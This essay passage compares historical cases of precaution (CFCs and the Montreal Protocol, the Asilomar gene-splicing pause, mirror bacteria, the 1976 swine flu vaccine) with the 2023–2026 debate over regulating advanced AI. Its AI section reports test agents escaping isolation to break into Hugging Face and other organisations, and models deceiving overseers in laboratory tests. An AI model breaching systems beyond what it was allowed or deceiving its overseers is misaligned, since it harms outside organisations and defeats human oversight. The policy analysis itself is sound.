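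Only five companies made CFCs in the United States, and DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply, so governments could negotiate with a few firms. Several of these had the laboratories to develop replacements and could expect to sell them at a higher price. The change also saved some users money. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, found it could redesign its soldering so that circuit boards needed no cleaning.

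The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and buying their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these rules changed each country's incentives, because once most of the market had joined, a country outside lost trade and gained little. The rules also kept producers from moving to non-member countries to avoid the controls.

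Poorer countries had a fair complaint, since they had caused little of the damage and many of their households were about to buy their first refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India joined only after the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay the additional cost of switching. The Ozone Secretariat reported that members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on US$695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money. It also reports that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far.

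Economics also helped the case for action in Washington. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an official estimate that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century. The benefits depend on the value assigned to the lives of people not yet born, but they would exceed the cost even if the estimate were a hundred times too high. By the same estimate, the American cuts would have paid for themselves even if no other country had made any.

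### DuPont changes its position

DuPont told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. Robert Kehoe had made the same promise about leaded petrol. For the next decade DuPont argued that no such evidence existed, because all the figures came from computer projections. It looked for substitutes for several years but largely gave up around 1981, once regulation had become less likely and it was clear that the alternatives would cost more.

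The industry's position began to shift in September 1986, when its lobby accepted a limit on the worldwide growth of CFC production. DuPont soon supported one too, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. By then, an environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to act. American producers feared a national ban that would leave their European competitors untouched, so they preferred a treaty.

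After the Montreal Protocol, DuPont still opposed stricter limits. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators who had asked the company to keep its old promise that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a NASA-organised panel of more than a hundred scientists concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. It also found that ozone over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3% since 1969. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

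James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw a commercial advantage in regulation, which would replace a cheap product with an expensive one that few competitors could make. This explains the company's support for a treaty better than the timing of its decisions, because the evidence changed between 4 March and 24 March while the commercial case stayed much the same. Still, CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and a company that depended on them might have interpreted the panel's report differently.

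### The "world avoided"

In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modeled what would have happened without any regulation, assuming that production of ozone-depleting substances would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, chemistry, radiation and winds affect one another, so a loss of ozone cools the stratosphere, which changes how air circulates and how fast ozone breaks down.

In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar holes lasted all year. In the 2050s the air over the tropics became cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole, and ozone in the lower stratosphere there fell to almost nothing within about five years. By 2060 the summer radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

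The simulation's growth rate of 3% a year was modest compared with the 1960s, when CFC production rose by around 10% a year. But it still multiplies annual production by ten between 1987 and 2065, and the simulation includes no reaction from anyone as the ozone vanishes. Governments would surely have acted at some point, so the simulation measures how bad the danger was, but not how much the world gained by signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987 rather than, say, 2000.

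A later study by Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) comes closer to answering that second question, because it stops in 2013. They estimated that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by then, a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011, and ozone loss over the northern mid-latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%. So a delay of 25 years would have done serious harm, though far less than the collapse of the 2050s.

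### Recovery so far

Every four years WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish an official assessment. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 edition projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The executive summary of the next edition is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). Cassella's *NASA Confirms* (2026), which covers this year's hole, gives the 2070s as the expected date for Antarctic recovery.

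Single years are a poor guide to the trend. In 2025 the hole was among the five weakest since 1992, and the ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and quotes Newman's estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

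The treaty has also had to deal with cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public. The treaty still exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, even though some of these chemicals leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that such leaks and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

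### Was this too late as well?

By 1987 companies had been selling CFCs for more than fifty years, and the ozone hole had been opening every spring since about 1980. Slaper's best case still includes almost 10% more skin cancer around 2060. Nobody can count these extra cases directly, because sunbathing has raised skin cancer numbers far more, but some will be fatal. "It takes a long time to heal stratospheric ozone," the environmental lawyer Durwood Zaelke says in Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts*.

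How late the response was depends on when the clock starts. For *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency asked the author of each case study to date the first warnings, and Farman wrote the one on ozone. Three starting points are possible:

| Counting from | Aerosol ban, 1978 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | End of CFC production in rich countries, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
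| First commercial production, about 1931 | 47 years | 56 years | 65 years |
| Molina and Rowland's theory, 1974 | 4 years | 13 years | 22 years |
| Report of the Antarctic hole, 1985 | 7 years before | 2 years | 11 years |

Counting from 1931 shows how long the damage had been building up, but does not justify blame. Nobody could measure CFCs in the air until Lovelock built his detector, and the gases that CFCs replaced were killing people. At most, one could have asked the makers to find out where such a durable gas went.

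The hole was the first visible damage to the ozone layer, but there had been earlier warnings. Counting from 1985 therefore makes governments look quicker than they were, since two years is a short time to negotiate any treaty.

The warning came in 1974, and the response was uneven. Banning aerosols was justified by 1976 at the latest, and the governments that did so acted quickly. A ban on refrigerants would have been much harder to defend then, because no safe substitute was available. The freeze that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 was a middle option. This temporary measure would have let existing users continue while giving chemists a reason to keep looking for replacements, but DuPont stopped looking.

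Those years of delay were harmful because of when they came. The assessments use 1980 as the benchmark for a healthy ozone layer, so if the whole world had stopped releasing CFCs around then, chlorine would not have risen far above its 1980 level and the hole might have stayed small. A freeze in one country would have achieved much less. But DuPont, which in 1986 promised substitutes within five years, might have had them ready by that year if it had kept working on them.

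## Recombinant DNA and swine flu: early action against dangers that proved small

Early limits on CFCs are easy to defend because the chemists who warned about them were right. In the mid-1970s Americans also acted early against two biological dangers that never materialised. One was that bacteria carrying spliced genes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. The other was a new influenza virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. The precautions on gene splicing delayed some experiments by a few months. The influenza campaign gave more than 40 million people a new vaccine, which probably paralysed a few hundred of them.

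### The pause in gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Around 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. The monkey virus causes tumours in some laboratory animals, and *E. coli*, the bacterium biologists generally used, lives in the human gut. An escaped bacterium might therefore carry tumour genes into people. Berg lectured on the work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, where about eighty people stayed up until midnight debating the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

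Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a gene-splicing method that many laboratories could copy. Researchers at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and Berg gathered a small group to do so. On 26 July 1974 the group published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. Both used plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on, or similar carriers. The first gave bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to the carriers. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the group asked only that researchers not splice other animal DNA "lightly", and Boyer and Cohen signed the letter too. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's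 *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast to decide what should replace the ban. Nearly all accepted that every experiment should have containment built into its design, either physical, such as a sealed room, or biological, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. *Trust in Science* describes the conference as refining the ban and partly lifting it. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, traces the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biomedical research, to the rules agreed there. The agency issued its first guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them.

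### A model or a mistake

The pause lasted seven months. It deprived no patient of a treatment, because in 1975 the techniques had "as yet" no practical use, according to the organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It also did little to slow the industry. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists had bacteria making human insulin. The guidelines were a heavier burden than the pause, since they covered far more experiments and stayed in force for years.

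The benefit of the pause is harder to judge. Scientists stopped the riskiest experiments for seven months, which gave them time to agree on rules but produced little new evidence about how risky the experiments were. The reassuring evidence came later, from work done under those rules. Recombinant bacteria now make many drugs, and nobody has traced an epidemic to such bacteria.

Admirers of Asilomar say that scientists noticed a possible danger before it had hurt anyone, restrained themselves and kept the public's trust. Scientists who wanted to stop the editing of human embryos followed its example, and people calling for a pause in AI development have cited it. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it because he thought it had frightened people about an imaginary danger. Other critics think the meeting did too little. Most of the people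 who wrote the rules would have to follow them themselves, and they left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda.

Watson's complaint relies on what biologists learned afterwards. In 1974 they knew of a plausible way the experiments could cause harm and could not rule it out, while a pause required little sacrifice and had a planned end. That was enough to justify the pause, though it would not have justified keeping strict rules once the experiments had proved safe. The pause was also unusually easy to organise because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and nobody was yet selling products based on it.

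### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now debating whether to forgo creating mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many molecules exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it, and so might the viruses and other microbes that normally kill bacteria.

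In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously hoped to make mirror organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They accepted that a mirror bacterium would find less to eat, but argued that a sturdy one could still spread. They thought such a bacterium was at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research institute RAND, gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

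Few scientists defend the idea of mirror life. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who thinks nearly everyone in the field agrees. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some researchers want a ban and others want heavy restrictions. Scientific advisers to the UN secretary-general issued a warning in 2026, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news. It adds that British government advisers see the danger as uncertain, because the reversed molecules that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells.

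RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* points out that these efforts have not yet produced an agreed way to decide which experiments to restrict. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so most of the scientists who oppose mirror bacteria want research on the molecules to continue. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the structure that assembles proteins. It could produce such drugs cheaply, but building one would also be a big step towards a mirror cell.

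After Asilomar, scientists could resume their experiments with weakened bacteria and watch for trouble as they went. In a separate strategy, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND argues that this approach would not work for mirror life, because there would be few warning signs and the organism might be impossible to contain after the first successful experiment. RAND recommends that the United States begin by seeking an understanding with China and other scientific powers.

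If the scientists are wrong about the danger, society will lose little by not making mirror cells, as long as nobody depends on them and work on mirror molecules continues. But it may be hard to find out that the scientists were wrong. Although researchers can test how immune cells react to mirror molecules, the decisive test would be to make a mirror cell.

### Fort Dix and the decision to vaccinate everyone

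In January 1976 influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey with 19,000 people, about a third of them recruits (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, 2006). Most of the sick had the usual strain, but several had swine flu, a virus like the one from 1918. One of these soldiers died after a forced march. Blood tests indicated that more than 200 recruits had caught swine flu from one another.

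The government's experts had good reasons to worry. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and as far as anyone knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. Vaccine had come too late for most people in 1957, when about 70,000 Americans died, and again in 1968, when about 33,000 died. This time there were several months to prepare. But nobody had found the virus outside the base, and most cases there were mild. Walter Dowdle, then a virologist at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), writes in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that in March there was no evidence either that a pandemic would occur or that it wouldn't.

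The decision whether to produce a vaccine could not wait. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and having just finished the next season's supply, they were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have delayed new production by months. On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee recommended vaccinating the population. One member suggested making the vaccine and storing it. David Sencer, the CDC's director, sent the health secretary a memorandum in favour of vaccinating everyone, in which he argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

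On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a group of experts that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines. All of them supported the programme, and Ford asked Congress for $135 million. He later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

Swine flu did not reappear that spring or summer. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. The manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine unless the government took over their liability for side effects. Sencer and Millar, two of the officials who ran the programme, say in their defence of it, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), that this demand convinced the public that something was wrong with the vaccine.

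Vaccination began in October and reached 45 million people in ten weeks, by Sencer and Millar's count. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, six of them fatal. The rate among vaccinated people was about one in 100,000 to 200,000, or 200 to 400 cases for every 40 million vaccinations. Among unvaccinated people it was less than one in a million. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and the epidemic never came.

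Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, put direct spending at over $100 million for the federal government and $24 million for state and local agencies. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. The suspension also interrupted vaccination against the ordinary flu strain circulating that winter, and elderly and sick people could not get that vaccine again until February 1977. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer the day vaccination resumed.

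### Two decisions made as one

Califano asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) concluded that the health authorities had lost much of their credibility because of the programme. Their main diagnosis, in the chapter *Reflections*, is that Sencer's memorandum tied together two separate decisions, making the vaccine and giving it to people, when only the first had a deadline in March. This helped Sencer get the whole programme approved, but it left everyone two weeks to consider vaccinating 200 million people.

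Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred to make the vaccine at once and begin mass vaccination only after a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also thought officials should have decided in March what evidence would make them change course. Because nobody had done this, Ford had no agreed reason to stop when the summer passed quietly. His advisers still told him that an epidemic was possible, and a quiet summer could not rule one out.

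Sencer and Millar reply that influenza might have spread faster than anyone could distribute a stored vaccine. Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist who developed the vaccine strain, also defends immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. The programme's pace gives some support to Sencer and Millar's argument, since vaccinating 200 million people at 4.5 million a week would take more than ten months. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have done it in two months after a new outbreak, when people would have been keener to get the vaccine, but nobody tested that claim.

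Waiting for a trigger would therefore also have been a gamble, but the government could have made it safer by vaccinating only the people most at risk and storing the rest of the vaccine. Making the vaccine was justified in March, when the roosters were about to be slaughtered. The case for giving it to healthy adults was much weaker by October, after eight months without another outbreak. Sencer and Millar themselves call the decision to start vaccinating "worthy of serious question and debate".

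The pause in gene splicing was far easier to adjust than the vaccination programme. It applied to two types of experiment and to researchers who had agreed to it among themselves, and the plan included a review conference from the start. The vaccination programme needed Congress, the manufacturers and every state health department, and it was publicly tied to the president. Sencer and Millar list the president's involvement among their lessons because a presidential initiative is harder to modify or stop. Officials could halt the campaign, as they did within weeks of the first reports of paralysis, but they could not reverse the vaccinations already given. Stockpiling the vaccine would have been a holding measure like the pause, whereas mass vaccination exposed healthy people to a risk of its own.

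### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Swine flu is one of the few false alarms that both supporters and critics of precaution accept. The European Environment Agency acknowledged that its 2001 report on early warnings had covered only dangers that governments neglected. Its editors had invited industry to suggest cases of needless precaution but found none of the suggestions suitable. The agency's second volume, in 2013, included Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 alleged false alarms. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had first published the review in 2007 as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

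The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books critical of regulation. The researchers counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed some restriction or other measure and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. They relied on international scientific reviews where these existed.

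| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

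The other three false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize because of a blight that did much less damage than feared. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected dangers, and that fear of false alarms should not prevent justified precautions.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that their criteria can class an unproven risk as real. He says they accepted disputed statistical associations as causes and treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. One entry on their list supports him. They class the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe.

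The 32 uncertain cases matter more to the total. A precaution counts as needless only once scientists are confident there was no danger, and they can rarely show that about a chemical. If half of these cases proved harmless, there could be as many as 20 false alarms instead of four. Even on the review's own classification, four of the 32 settled cases were false alarms, and this rate of one in eight is more useful than four in 88.

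Counting cases also reveals little about the harm caution can do. The review excludes the scare over the measles vaccine because no government restricted it, although fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. It excludes nuclear power because critics of precaution had ignored radioactive waste and the cost of building plants, but that does not answer their point that the United States burned more fossil fuel instead. It also cannot count drugs or machines that nobody developed because the rules discouraged them. Hansen and Tickner reply that false alarms can prompt useful research and that governments can usually correct them quickly. The United States did correct its swine flu response quickly, but it kept warning labels on saccharin for more than twenty years. The review covered only health and the environment, and needless action in other areas can be far deadlier, as in Iraq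 in 2003.

The review establishes that many well-known stories of overreaction are wrong. Critics of regulation had every reason to choose their best examples, and Hansen and Tickner judged nearly a third of the dangers these critics called imaginary to be real. But the review covers only precautions that critics complained about, so it cannot show how often early action proves needless.

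## Advanced AI, 2023 to 2026: choosing when to restrain a technology before the outcome is known

Nobody knows yet how advanced AI will turn out, unlike the swine flu of 1976, which did not spread, and spliced bacteria, which caused no epidemic. Some people who want to restrain AI fear that criminals or governments will use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Others fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and lose control of it. As of early December 2026, legislators have to decide what to do without knowing whether these warnings are right.

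### From the pause letter to the waiting period

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but no major developer stopped. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them for anything risky.

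In 2025 Congress considered the opposite step, a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called this "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. That July the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the proposal.

A year later OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. It believed it had isolated them, but in July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

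In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Later that month it signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

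In an exit poll for the November elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Democrats, who mostly favour regulation, won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Both majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

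On 30 November Amodei published an essay on what a federal law should contain. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles, which would apply to companies whose models are the most capable or close to it.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments when training or internal use begins, as well as before release, and public reports of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
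| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or licensed bodies, with power to block a model | Allows outside tests, which cannot block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators with access close to that of employees | Let METR see internal data and interview staff |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve its successors | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
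| Safety thresholds | No training or release above a given capability without matching safeguards | Delayed training its next model from November to January |

The waiting period, the newest idea on this list, is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and those build still better ones, with little human involvement. Amodei says models cannot yet do this alone but may be able to soon, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. If every new model had to wait 90 days before working on the next, the cycle could repeat at most four times a year. A 60-day wait would allow six cycles, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. The rule would therefore matter most if AI cut the time needed to develop a model from months to weeks.

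Congress may act on part of this. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the proposed FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. A three-year override of state rules is also under discussion. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes it because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

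### Evidence of danger and growing dependence

Since the pause letter, people have learned more about the dangers of AI while businesses and investors have come to depend on it more.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Scams and faked images | Some models deceive their overseers in laboratory tests | Anthropic says Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude for spying | Agents under test break into outside organisations |
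| Developers' own findings | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their first danger thresholds | OpenAI rates a model a "medium" risk for helping to make weapons | Both companies add safeguards against biological weapons as a precaution | OpenAI rates a model "critical" for cyberattacks |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | Over $20 billion | Nearly $70 billion, by one unconfirmed report |
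| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $150 billion | About $245 billion | About $410 billion | About $725 billion planned |

Until 2025, dependence on AI clearly grew faster than the evidence of danger. OpenAI's revenue rose tenfold in two years, and ChatGPT went from about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 to 800 million in October 2025. Over the same period, the evidence of danger was mainly laboratory results and precautionary ratings. In 2026 the evidence changed more abruptly than spending, because AI agents caused real break-ins that nobody had asked for.

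The two have no common unit, and the evidence of danger is especially hard to measure. Incidents come to light only if somebody notices and reports them, so a rising count may partly reflect better monitoring or wider use. Developers also rate their own models, and may understate a danger to avoid delay or overstate it to advertise their product's power. OpenAI rewrote its scale in 2025, so "medium" and "critical" come from different versions.

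The financial figures are more precise, but they are an imperfect measure of entrenchment. The four companies also build data centres for other purposes, and they can cancel planned spending. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years, but a company that ran short of money would have to renegotiate such commitments. More importantly, a limit on training stronger models would let today's customers keep using existing ones, like the British smokers who can still buy cigarettes under the generational ban. The heaviest losses would fall on investors who have paid for future growth, and there are now many more of them. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares in November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

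Politics has moved in both directions. Less than a month after the election, Congress passed a law to speed up permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centres. According to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026), 46 Democrats in the House and 15 in the Senate voted for it.

### Four views on when to act

David Sacks, a former chief White House adviser on AI, thinks it is too early to restrict development. In May 2025, before the break-ins, he said that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry but that companies had exaggerated it far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that supports him. In August 2026 he focused on how a regulator would work, predicting that models would queue for approval as drivers do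 at a licensing office.

The better argument for waiting is that legislators may write the wrong rules. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, favors punishing harmful uses of AI under existing law. Fraud committed with a chatbot, for example, is already illegal. This approach works when a court can identify a culprit and compensate the victims, but it would be of little use after a disaster that killed millions. Even Andreessen Horowitz wants a national transparency standard and protection against catastrophic cyberattacks.

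Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, took the danger of premature rules seriously in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024). He thought research might need decades to produce mature methods of managing AI's risks, and proposed that companies adopt rough safety rules at once and revise them often. David Collingridge gave similar advice about new technologies in 1980. Karnofsky's proposal depends on companies being willing to tighten their rules even when that is expensive.

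Amodei wants to slow AI development now, and has asked for stronger measures as the evidence has changed. In 2025 he wanted companies to disclose their safety practices. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory tests, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so slowing down would give them time to make it safer. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

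OpenAI also wants limits. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on the same day that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This would give rival companies a common scale. But later training can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so developers who relied on perplexity alone could miss a dangerous improvement.

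Critics of this approach doubt that the companies will slow down enough. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's training dates, and that the company had already told investors about the delay in October. The writer still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic also kept smaller research projects going, which will recover some of the lost time. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei's principles but worries that companies could satisfy the required reports and tests without becoming safer. He also says the companies have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised.

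Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently. Casar answered Amodei's essay with "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A waiting period would delay superintelligence, but people might be no better able to control it when it arrived. If the first serious failure could not be undone, nobody could learn from it. The same argument is made against making mirror bacteria. A ban would not require any customer to give up superintelligence, because no one uses it yet.

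A ban on superintelligence would be hard to draft because legislators cannot easily say where ordinary AI ends and superintelligence begins. A model may be far better than any human at mathematics and still be unreliable at simple errands. Companies would also approach superintelligence by improving products people already use, so a ban would have to stop useful work well before anyone was sure it was dangerous. Altman and Brockman accept part of the argument for a ban. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, but they have not said what evidence would make them stop.

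Others think it is too late to do anything but adapt. Companies in several countries know how to train capable models, and nobody can recall a model the public has already downloaded. If the technology will spread anyway, as is often claimed about AI, governments would do better to strengthen their defences. For example, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that, after recent advances in cryptography, American agencies and eight technology companies have urged a rapid change to encryption that quantum computers could not break. The White House says that the discoveries AI companies have made so far "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

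Better defences are worth having whichever of the other views is right. But people can adapt only to harm that leaves them time and the means to respond. Even though today's models have spread, it may still be possible to restrain the next ones, because they need far more computing power and only a few companies can afford to train them.

### China, lost benefits and incumbents

The usual objection to any American limit is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic's American rivals also waited and Chinese companies did not, its six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. One such delay would leave most of the lead intact, but a long series of them might eliminate it.

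Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by restricting its access to advanced chips while negotiating with it on safety. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks. However, the restrictions have had gaps. By May 2026 the American commerce department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole the department did not address until November.

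Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips, along with location trackers on some chips. According to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for safer AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the proposed controls will pass as high as 65%. The China objection is therefore stronger against a slowdown without these controls. It does not apply to an agreement that China joined and others could verify, but no such agreement exists. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei has never said whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country took part.

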